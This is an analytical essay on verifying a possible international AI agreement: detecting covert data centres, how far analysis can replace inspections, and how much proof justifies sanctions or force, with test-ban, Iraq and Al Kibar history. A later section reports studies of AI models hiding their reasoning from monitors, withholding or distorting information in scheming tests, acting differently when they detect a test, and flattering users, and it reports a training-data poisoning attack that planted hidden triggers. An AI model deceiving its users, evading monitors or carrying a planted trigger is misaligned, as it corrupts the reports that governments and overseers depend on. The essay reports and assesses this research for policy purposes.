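An agency could estimate how many sites it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Suppose satellites find 40 undeclared data centers, a search of financial records finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The financial search found half of the sites that the satellites found. If it also found half of all undeclared sites, there are 60 in total. Together the two searches found 50, so they missed about ten.

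This method, which biologists use to count fish, works only if the searches are independent. A state that hid a site from satellites would probably also have paid for it through shell companies. Sites that both searches are likely to miss have little effect on the number found by both, so the true number of missed sites could be much larger than ten. The estimate would be less reliable for the covert projects the agency cares about than for ordinary undeclared data centers.

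A government could instead test its searchers directly by having one team disguise working data centers in its own territory or an ally's, and another team try to find them using only the kinds of data available on a foreign state. If the searchers found seven of ten sites, the true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93% at 95% confidence, so a precise estimate would require many more sites. The hiding team would also have to match the skill and funding of the state it was imitating.

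## How many inspections could better analysis replace?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and one of their main disputes was over the number of inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year to Soviet territory, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats this as a warning for people designing limits on AI, arguing that each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, rather than on seismic measurements.

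The doubt arose because seismometers could record an underground explosion, but scientists could not always tell the recording from that of an earthquake. In 1958, scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in continental areas would look just like a deep explosion of about five kilotons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. To settle such a case, inspectors would have to visit the site and look for signs of a test, such as radioactive debris.

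Better analysis could therefore replace some inspections. If 40 ambiguous events occurred on Soviet territory in a year and one was a secret test, three randomly chosen inspections would have a 7.5% chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 17.5% chance. If better seismology cut the ambiguous events to 17, three inspections would have about the same chance as seven did before.

The American demand fell from 20 visits a year in 1960 to ten and then seven as seismology improved. By March 1963, The Harvard Crimson argued that advances in detection made even seven look unwarranted. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly offered to spread 30 visits over seven years, or just over four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

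Better seismology reduced the number of visits Washington wanted, but it did not make Moscow more willing to host them. According to a chronology in TIME, Moscow proposed three visits in August 1960, withdrew the idea in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", and returned to two or three in 1963. ADST (2016), an association that records diplomatic history, reports that Moscow considered instruments outside a country's borders to be enough.

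The location of the inspections mattered too. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two small, remote areas. Most inspections could have taken place there, far from most of what Moscow wanted to hide. The Americans had raised the idea several times, but neither side had made specific proposals.

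The negotiators eventually dropped underground tests from the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, and reached agreement after 12 days of talks in July 1963 (JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Underground testing continued intensively (*On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76*, 2007). Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly limit only training sites large enough to see from outside, but this would leave smaller sites unrestricted, as underground tests were.

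### What seismology settled later

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismometers could easily detect explosions that large, so the argument moved from whether a test had happened to how big it was. The treaty took effect only in December 1990, after the two governments agreed on rules that let each measure the other's larger tests on site.

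A 1996 treaty bans nuclear tests of any size, and an international network of sensors already monitors for them. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of roughly a kiloton or less, without any inspector entering the country. For explosions of the size that worried negotiators in 1963, remote analysis has replaced most of the inspections they argued about.

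Better analysis has not replaced all inspections for nuclear tests. A state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Daley explains that the method's practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a test ban emphasized the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters emphasized the difficulties. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty therefore provides for on-site inspections, but no state can demand one under the treaty because it has never entered into force.

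### Choosing which sites to visit

Suppose an agency is looking for a covert AI project at one of 200 suspect sites, and its inspectors can visit 20 a year. If they choose sites at random, they have a 10% chance of finding the project in a year. If an AI analyst ranks the sites and puts the right one in its top 20 four times out of five, inspecting those 20 raises the chance to 80%.

The table extends this to other numbers of visits. It assumes that when the real site is in the top 20, it is equally likely to be at any of those 20 ranks, and that below the top 20 the ranking is no better than chance.

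| Visits a year | Chance of finding the site, random choice | Chance of finding the site, ranked choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 28% |
| 20 | 10% | 80% |
| 160 | 80% | 96% |

Inspectors choosing sites at random would need 160 visits to match 20 chosen from the AI analyst's ranking, so the ranking would replace seven visits out of eight. Three visits chosen from the ranking would do slightly better than 20 random ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how well an AI system ranks suspected data centers.

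Analysis can't replace all of the last 20 visits. With no visits, the agency would have only a list of 20 sites, each with a 4% chance of being the real one. The real site also has to be among the 200 suspects. If the suspects came from the image screen that had no usable pictures of 30% of buildings, the real site would be among them about 67% of the time, and the overall chance of finding it would fall from 80% to 53%.

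If the state learned how the AI analyst ranked sites, it could disguise its project. If that cut the project's chance of a top-20 place to below 10%, inspectors would do better choosing sites at random. Reserving some visits for random choice would help little, because five random visits among the 180 lower-ranked sites would find a project hidden there less than 3% of the time. Asking a second analyst, human or machine, to make its own list from different data would probably help more.

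### Getting inspectors through the door in time

Visiting an undeclared site requires a challenge inspection. The MIRI treaty draft copies the procedure for these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member may request a visit to any place in another member's territory to resolve a question about compliance. Harack warns that states could abuse this right by asking to see places for reasons unrelated to the agreement. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

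Chips are easier to remove than most evidence of a weapons program. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country and has up to 108 hours after that to let them into the site. A hall with 10,000 chips holds about 1,250 servers. If removing and loading each server took four hours of labor, 200 workers could empty the hall in 25 hours. Chips also leave no residue like the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors can find by swabbing surfaces.

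The host would still have to explain an empty hall with 12 megawatts of power and cooling. The convention also requires the host to record vehicles leaving the site, starting no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. An AI analyst could add to this by directing satellites to the site as soon as the inspection is requested and looking for trucks in the images. In this case, better analysis makes the visit more useful but does not replace it.

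### What only access can settle

Finding hidden sites is only one part of checking compliance with an agreement. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates it from checking that the owners of declared data centers use them in permitted ways, and from checking that they account for all the computing done there. A rational cheater would choose the route least likely to expose the violation. If analysts found 90% of hidden sites but monitors caught only 20% of hidden training in declared data centers, cheaters would use the declared ones, and finding 99% of hidden sites would not change that.

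#### Which workload is running

The owner of a declared data center could train a forbidden model on some of its chips while claiming that all of them serve customers. In a data center the size of Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 1% of the computing power equals about 11,000 H100s. That is enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit, in just over three months. These chips would draw roughly 9 megawatts, which would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation at a site that uses about a hundred times as much.

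Harack concludes that outside monitoring can't reliably verify compliance with rules about computation. Even very good intelligence gives only occasional glimpses, and a state can lose its access whenever the other side improves its security.

Harack instead proposes that equipment inside the data center record a "cryptographic commitment" for each computation. This is a short string of characters that can later be used to check that a record hasn't been changed, but doesn't reveal what the record contains. The owner could later send selected records to a neutral data center built and guarded by both governments. Computers there would check that the records matched the commitments and that the computations followed the rules, and would report only the result.

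Inspectors would still have to check the equipment at the start and return from time to time. Harack thinks equipment outside the chips might take only months of focused work to design and install, though the full system would take a few years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about devices that tap the traffic between chips. The strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign some AI hardware. Power sensors are simpler, but at a site like Colossus 2 a measurement error of 5% would be enough to hide 55,000 chips.

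#### Whether the chips match the records

The world has millions of AI chips, and Harack considers it infeasible to inspect all of them often. Random sampling would greatly reduce the work. If 1,000 chips were missing from a declared stock of 100,000, inspectors who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. At five minutes per chip, that would take 25 hours, compared with about 8,300 hours for the whole stock. If only 100 chips were missing, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

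An AI analyst could choose a better sample of servers to inspect by looking for unusual repair records or network activity. But somebody still has to read the serial numbers, or install a camera that both sides trust.

#### Whether there are hidden rooms

Checking serial numbers won't find chips that were never in the records. A separate room with 1,000 chips would take up about 100 square meters, or 1% of a 10,000-square-meter hall, and satellites can't image interior walls. The design checks that Baker and colleagues suggest could start during construction. An inspector who arrives later could still compare the building's interior and exterior measurements and trace the power cables.

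This kind of visit reveals little beyond what the inspector came to check, which is the data center's layout, machines and cables. Harack therefore expects states to find these visits easier to accept than Cold War missile inspections, provided they keep AI hardware away from military equipment. Checking the workload is much more sensitive because it involves the models, data and code that developers most want to protect.

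### Would states let anyone in?

Researchers disagree about how much access an agreement needs. Some think outside monitoring and chip tracking could provide most of the verification. Scher and Thiergart favor chip tracking, and Baker and colleagues include it among their main methods for ruling out hidden sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and visits to suspect sites as supplements that a careful state could evade.

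Chip tracking would still require inspectors, however. Many of them would check shipments at a handful of chip factories instead of searching thousands of possible hiding places, with spot checks on the chips afterwards. This would greatly reduce the inspection work, but mainly for new chips. Tracking also can't show what the chips are computing.

Scher and colleagues want inspectors at the data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but adds that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Keeping five inspectors on duty around the clock at one site takes about 25 people, so 400 sites would need about 10,000. The strictest form of auditing the paper describes, which combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

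Many existing proposals contain little about hidden sites. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellites, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence, and two list no method for finding hidden computing capacity.

A third group doubts that states would accept close monitoring. Daley argues that better analysis can make access harder to negotiate, because the AI that finds violations can also extract secrets from the data a state shares to show its compliance. A series of simple reports that a data center had followed the rules might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. The other side could also store the data and reanalyze it years later with a better model.

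Daley expects this to become a cycle. A state that fears such analysis shares less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other state use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first state more afraid of spying. If he is right, an AI analyst could reduce both the number of inspections an agency needs and the number a rival will allow.

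History gives the doubters some support. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus. Before 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union verified their nuclear arms agreements with their own satellites and sensors, according to Harack. That year they signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that allowed each side's inspectors onto the other's territory, and by 1991 they had agreed on 500 pages of verification rules for long-range weapons. Seismology and satellites had been improving for decades by then, but the Soviet Union's willingness to admit inspectors grew out of a political change under Mikhail Gorbachev, which better analysis could not have produced.

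Daley does think states could slow the cycle. They could design monitoring equipment to collect only what an agreement requires, and let the inspected side check what the equipment collected. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but not against a hostile state. Governments could also test monitoring methods together before negotiating. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Negotiators of an AI agreement probably don't have that long, so Daley recommends short rounds of tests that begin with national or unofficial exercises.

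### How the answer changes with the task

Better analysis could replace the most visits when the task is finding a site. In the illustrative calculation, it replaced seven out of eight. The real reduction depends on how complete the list of suspected sites is and how well the sites are disguised, so it might be far smaller against a state that hides them well. The International Atomic Energy Agency's experience suggests that analysis and inspections should be combined. It has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to Baker and colleagues, and its inspectors could then ask to visit the suspected sites.

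Establishing what a site does usually requires someone or something inside it. One well-timed visit might be enough to show that an undeclared building holds AI chips, but a declared data center's use can change from day to day, so it has to be checked repeatedly. Outside analysis replaces almost none of this access, but AI might replace some of the human inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could examine models and code inside a secure facility, and that the operators could then erase the auditors' memory, which is impossible with a human inspector. Both governments would have to trust the auditors and be confident that the owner had not tampered with the records they read.

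Inspections are hardest to replace when a violation has to be proved to others. An agency that has to protect an informant could ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors from several countries could then report what they saw. The request might still make the host suspect an informant. If the agency regularly requested visits from a ranked list of sites, it could cite the list as its reason for choosing that building.

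The host might refuse an inspection. Treaty members could treat a refusal as a violation, as they can in nuclear arms control, but an honest state may also have secrets to protect. If 90% of cheating states and 30% of honest ones would refuse, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Nuclear inspection rules partly address this by letting the host cover unrelated equipment or limiting inspectors to outside measurements. If similar rules for data centers cut the refusal rate of honest states to 5% and left that of cheating states at 90%, the ratio would rise to 18.

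## Can an AI's unexplained conclusion justify action against a state?

Suppose an AI analyst concludes that a windowless hall with a 12-megawatt power connection is 95% likely to hold a covert project. The host state refuses an inspection, and nobody can reconstruct how the AI reached its figure. Whether another government should act on the estimate depends on the action it is considering, because some actions would do far more harm than others if the estimate were wrong.

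Let B be the harm a government prevents by acting against a real project, and M the harm it does by acting against an innocent site. If p is the probability that the project is real, acting makes sense only if

p × B > (1 − p) × M, which means p > M ÷ (B + M).

The ratios in the table are illustrative.

| Use of the finding | What a mistake costs | Can the government undo it? | M compared with B | Probability needed |
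|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead for further searching | A satellite image and a few days' work | Yes | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Ground for sanctions | Lost trade, retaliation, lost trust | Partly | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ground for force | Deaths, and possibly a war | No | 9 to 1 | 90% |

An agency needs very little proof to follow a lead. It can order a better picture of a building on a 1% suspicion without knowing why the software flagged it. The stakes rise if following the lead means hacking a utility or intercepting engineers' calls.

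Sanctions usually work better when other countries join in, so the accuser has to persuade people who haven't seen its evidence. Daley proposes that the parties to an agreement decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and set graduated consequences for it, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access.

The last row is the most disputed. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone could reverse its ratio, and the formula would then justify a strike at 10% confidence, even though nine out of ten strikes would hit innocent sites. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects frightened leaders to demand that a suspected state prove its innocence "to a level I find sufficient" or see its AI infrastructure destroyed. But the formula compares a strike only with doing nothing. If an inspection could settle the matter first, a strike at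 10% confidence would be reckless even on this view of the danger.

Even with proof, a state would face other legal obstacles to using force. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Training a model is not in itself an armed attack, and China and the United States can each veto a Council resolution.

### What analysts and courts require

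ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, sets rules for how analysts explain their judgments. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires them to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and name developments that would change their minds.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable something is, on a scale from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. Two analysts might both say there is a 70% chance that the hall is an AI data center, one after checking its deliveries and power contract, the other because most similar halls turned out to be AI data centers. A single new fact could change the second estimate much more than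 the first. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

According to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, the 2007 version of the directive did not define confidence levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. The directive also doesn't set how likely a conclusion must be before a government should act on it. Still, a bare "95%" from an AI analyst would plainly fail its requirements, because nobody could separate the evidence from the assumptions.

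The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states that accept its authority, dealt with a similar problem in a 1949 judgment. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Because Britain couldn't investigate freely on Albanian territory, the court let it rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

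The court sent experts to the coast to test what lookouts could have seen. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible. It rejected a more serious charge, that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance, because Britain had not proved it with enough certainty. It also ruled that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel without permission, although Britain said it had done so to secure evidence.

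In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more on inference because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. A state hiding a data center has the same control, so the same allowance would help its accuser. But the court wanted a series of linked facts that led to a single conclusion, and judges can't examine the links if an AI supplies only the conclusion.

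In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice rejected a self-defense claim despite considerable evidence. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged a warship. It offered satellite images and witness statements about the missile, which the court found insufficient. Other mines near the damaged warship had serial numbers that matched those of mines on a captured Iranian ship, and the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

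Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the court had never stated what standard of proof it was applying. The court probably wouldn't hear a case about a covert AI project, because neither China nor the United States accepts its general authority. Its rulings matter here mainly as a guide to what might persuade governments that don't trust the accuser.

### Iraq, where confident analysts were wrong

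In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no such weapons. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, also known as the Robb-Silberman Commission, to explain the error. In March 2005 it concluded that the agencies had collected very little good intelligence and had not told policymakers how little they had.

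The nuclear judgment rested largely on high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for uranium centrifuges, but the Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for rockets. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the tubes had the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts kept asking whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and they could. But to estimate a likelihood ratio, they also needed to ask how probable the purchase was if Iraq had no nuclear program.

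When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". Iraq would have given the same explanation whether or not it was guilty, so the statement should hardly have changed the odds. The commission found that analysts had come to treat even contradictory facts as support for their theory, so almost nothing could disprove it. They had also shifted the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons.

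After the 1991 Gulf War, intelligence agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. They were determined not to repeat the mistake, which biased them toward overestimating the program later. An AI analyst could acquire the same bias if its developers penalized it heavily for missing one covert project.

Most of the information on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA officials had serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council in February 2003. Powell was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech, but the doubts never reached him.

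Inspectors meanwhile searched Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) counts 731 inspections at 411 sites by the UN commission for chemical, biological and missile work, and 237 at 148 sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectors found illegal missiles and some empty chemical warheads, but no mobile laboratories and no sign of a nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, who led the UN commission, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that his teams had visited a great many sites named by intelligence agencies but had found something at only three, and that none of it involved weapons of mass destruction.

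Those empty sites should have been treated as strong evidence against the weapons claims. If 20 named sites had each had an independent one-in-five chance of holding weapons, the chance of finding all 20 empty would have been only about 1%. People who believed the claims could answer that Iraq was moving its weapons around, as intelligence agencies had told the inspectors.

The inspectors couldn't prove that Iraq had no weapons either, because its records didn't account for many old ones. Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that nobody should infer hidden weapons just from gaps in Iraq's accounts, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). The same caution would apply to gaps in a country's chip records.

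It is unclear to what extent better analysis would have changed events. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, and the war went ahead even though the agencies had only "moderate confidence" in their nuclear judgment.

### Al Kibar, where one judgment was strong and another weak

In the spring of 2007, Israeli officials showed the White House photographs taken inside a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. American agencies studied them alongside satellite images and concluded that the building was a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and similar in design to the one at Yongbyon.

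The agencies reported high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program. A weapon would also have required a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel and people working on the bomb itself, and the agencies had found neither.

American officials said in 2008 that the reactor was unsuited to producing electricity or doing research, and a bomb program was the obvious explanation. Their confidence in a weapons program was low because they lacked direct evidence of the remaining steps, not because they thought one unlikely.

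Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he told Olmert he couldn't justify attacking a sovereign country unless US intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons program. Bush proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. The confidence levels gave him one reason to refuse, and others included the failure in Iraq and the large American force still fighting there. Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

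The two governments largely agreed on the facts but needed different amounts of proof. Olmert thought a Syrian bomb would threaten Israel's existence, so proof of a reactor was enough for him.

The intelligence was right about the reactor. Syria denied it, cleared the rubble and put up a new building on the site. International inspectors visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles, but their agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. A strike may make the accuser's case harder to prove, because the strike and the clean-up destroy evidence.

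An AI analyst should separate its claims in the same way. Suppose it gives a 95% probability that a hall holds AI chips, a 60% probability that the chips, if present, are training a model above a legal limit, and a 50% probability that such a model would be dangerous. The probability of all three is about 29%. A headline reporting "95% confidence in a covert AI project" would lead a minister to overestimate the danger more than threefold.

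### Do a model's reasons explain its answer?

An agency could ask the AI analyst to explain its conclusion. Current "reasoning" models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text often reads like a careful memo. The written reasoning is *faithful* if it includes the considerations that determined the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether AI models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that the user favored option C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

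In an intelligence agency, the hint might be a minister's known opinion. The AI analyst could reach the minister's conclusion because of that opinion, then support it in a memo with facts about chillers and power contracts, all of which might be true. This is a realistic worry. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

Other evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model monitoring another for cheating on programming tasks caught far more when it read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. However, after OpenAI trained the monitored model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. Google DeepMind researchers found that models have more trouble hiding their intentions on tasks they can't do without written steps. Investigating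 a covert project would probably be such a task, so a model's written reasoning about it may be more informative than the answers to multiple-choice questions.

Better models may not be easier to check. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began rolling out in September 2026, is harder to monitor.

Models can also mislead their users on purpose. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research published results from scenarios designed to tempt models into withholding or distorting important information. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of cases. After special training the rate fell to 0.4%, but the real improvement may be smaller because the models sometimes recognized that they were being tested, which made them behave better. Ordinary work offers fewer temptations than these scenarios.

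Random checks would catch an AI analyst that misreports often, but would probably miss one that distorts a single crucial report. If it distorted 1% of its reports, auditors who rechecked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one distortion. If it distorted only the crucial report, auditors who rechecked 5% of all reports would have a 5% chance of finding it.

Human analysts also give reasons that don't match how they reached their views, and the Iraq estimate gave pages of reasons for a wrong conclusion. But the CIA's argument about the dimensions of the aluminum tubes gave the Department of Energy something specific to dispute. If the CIA had offered only a number from a machine, the department's experts could have disagreed with it, but they couldn't have pointed to an error in the reasoning.

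A good enough track record could make explanations less important. Doctors use some drugs without fully understanding how they work because trials show they are effective. An AI analyst that had made 300 accusations without a mistake would probably be wrong less than 1% of the time on similar cases. But agencies don't have nearly 300 confirmed covert AI projects to test an analyst on. A state that is trying to fool the analyst can also make the next case unlike the earlier ones.

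### An analyst built by the accuser

The states and companies with the most capable AI also have the most to gain from stopping a rival. If an American model concluded that a Chinese data center was illegal, Beijing would suspect that someone had trained it to reach that conclusion. The model's developer might also profit from sanctions on a Chinese competitor. Washington would have the same suspicions about a Chinese model.

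An accusing state could bias its AI without acting dishonestly. Its agencies choose which documents the AI reads, and most of those would come from years of looking for wrongdoing by the accused state.

The accuser or the state under investigation could also deliberately tamper with the model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Planting a trigger may therefore not require control of much of the training data. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and leading models are much larger, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could plant a false accusation in one.

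Unlike a human analyst, an AI can repeat the same investigation a thousand times with one detail changed. An agency could replace the accused state's name with an ally's and see whether the conclusion changes. It could also remove one piece of evidence at a time. These tests would show what drives the answer without relying on the AI's own account. They would be less reliable if the model worked out the country from other details or recognized that it was being tested.

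### Evidence that people can check without the AI

An AI can be very useful for finding evidence that people then confirm themselves. If it discovers that a frozen-food company bought 1,250 AI servers, an investigator can look up the customs record and phone the supplier. The case then rests on the purchase, so it no longer matters how the AI noticed it.

This works less well when the conclusion depends on hundreds of weak clues. Suppose the AI combines 500 independent clues and assigns each a likelihood ratio of 1.05. Together they multiply the odds by about 40 billion, which would make the accusation virtually certain even if the starting odds were one in 100,000. If the true average ratio were 1.02, they would multiply the odds by only about 20,000, and the probability that the accusation is true would be 17%. No reviewer could tell 1.05 from 1.02 by looking at the clues. When deciding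 on sanctions or force, a government should probably ignore any part of the AI's confidence that depends on such fine distinctions.

An AI could also mislead by choosing which true facts to show, so a second team with its own access to the raw data would have to look for evidence of innocence.

Secrecy is the usual objection to sharing the evidence itself. A photograph can reveal what a satellite can see, and a document can expose the person who copied it. The United States and Israel said almost nothing about Al Kibar for more than seven months before American officials released photographs in April 2008. Courts make some allowance for secrecy. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval documents on those grounds, and the court did not hold the refusal against it.

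For sensitive tests of how well a monitoring system works, Daley suggests a security-cleared or jointly trusted panel that would publish its conclusions and uncertainty range but keep the methods secret. A similar panel could review an accusation, but it would have to see the raw evidence. An agency protecting an informant inside the data hall might refuse to show that evidence to anyone from the accused country.

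### Several models, or a neutral one

Agreement between several AI models would be reassuring if the models made different mistakes. The Iraq estimate shows how agreement can mislead. The US Army's specialists on conventional weapons wrongly judged that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets, which made the CIA more confident. The agencies that intercept signals and interpret images then sided with the CIA, although metal tubes were outside their expertise. The Department of Energy rejected the CIA's view of the tubes but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because of reports that it was seeking African uranium. Reports of a deal with Niger later turned out to be based on forged documents.

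A conclusion would be more convincing if an American and a Chinese model both reached it, because their builders have opposing interests. But the accuser would have to give its secret data to the Chinese model, and the accused state could instruct a model it controls to disagree.

An international body could instead run one model that both governments had examined. Each government could check that the body was using the agreed version by running that version on the same documents and comparing the results. They couldn't be sure that the model had no hidden bias, because nobody can yet reliably detect one by examining a model's billions of internal numbers.

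Neutral analysts judged Iraq's nuclear program correctly before the 2003 invasion. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program and no indication that Iraq had tried to import the aluminum tubes for centrifuges (United Nations, 2003). The invasion began 13 days later, which shows that a neutral body can be right and still lack the power to stop a government that has already decided to act.

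*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that its author drafted with several AI systems, argues that however good the monitoring is in the AI 2040 story, a person under pressure still has to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a covert project. The essay proposes a shared code of conduct for leaders, which seems a weak remedy because no one could enforce it.

### Looking before acting

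Inspection does the most to correct an AI's mistakes, because it produces new evidence. Suppose an AI analyst judges each of 100 sites 90% likely to host a covert training project, and 90 of them do. Striking all 100 would destroy 10 innocent sites. If a government instead waited for findings from inspectors who recognized 95% of real projects and wrongly accused 1% of innocent sites, it would spare nearly all of the 10 and miss four or five of the 90 real projects. If the hosts had emptied half of the real sites before the inspectors arrived, it would miss about 47.

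The objection is that checking takes time. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Blix told the Security Council in March 2003 that verifying Iraq's disarmament would take months. Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, answered that inspections without an end date would not disarm Iraq unless it cooperated fully and immediately.

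The risk from a delay depends on the project. The AI Futures Project estimated that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so two months of inspections would add little risk. Two months could matter against a much larger project that was close to finishing, but the government would need evidence of how close it was, and an AI's unexplained estimate of the deadline is no better as evidence than its unexplained accusation. Once the owners have copied the finished model elsewhere, bombing the data center prevents much less harm, so by the formula above a strike would need more certainty than before.

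Blix (2004), in *The Importance of Inspections*, accepted that a government that learns of an imminent attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 can't sit and wait. But he argued that other countries would accept action without the Security Council's authorization only if it rested on solid intelligence, and that Iraq had damaged their faith in such intelligence. He also thought that continued inspections would have made the Iraq war harder to launch, since inspectors could have visited every suspected site and found nothing.

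A state's refusal to admit inspectors doesn't prove that it has a covert project either. Blix thought that Saddam Hussein preferred to look defiant although he had no weapons of mass destruction, and only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew of some of his decisions to give them up. A treaty could reasonably require a state to open a named building at short notice, which an innocent state can do, but not to prove that no covert project exists anywhere on its territory, because no inspection could show that.
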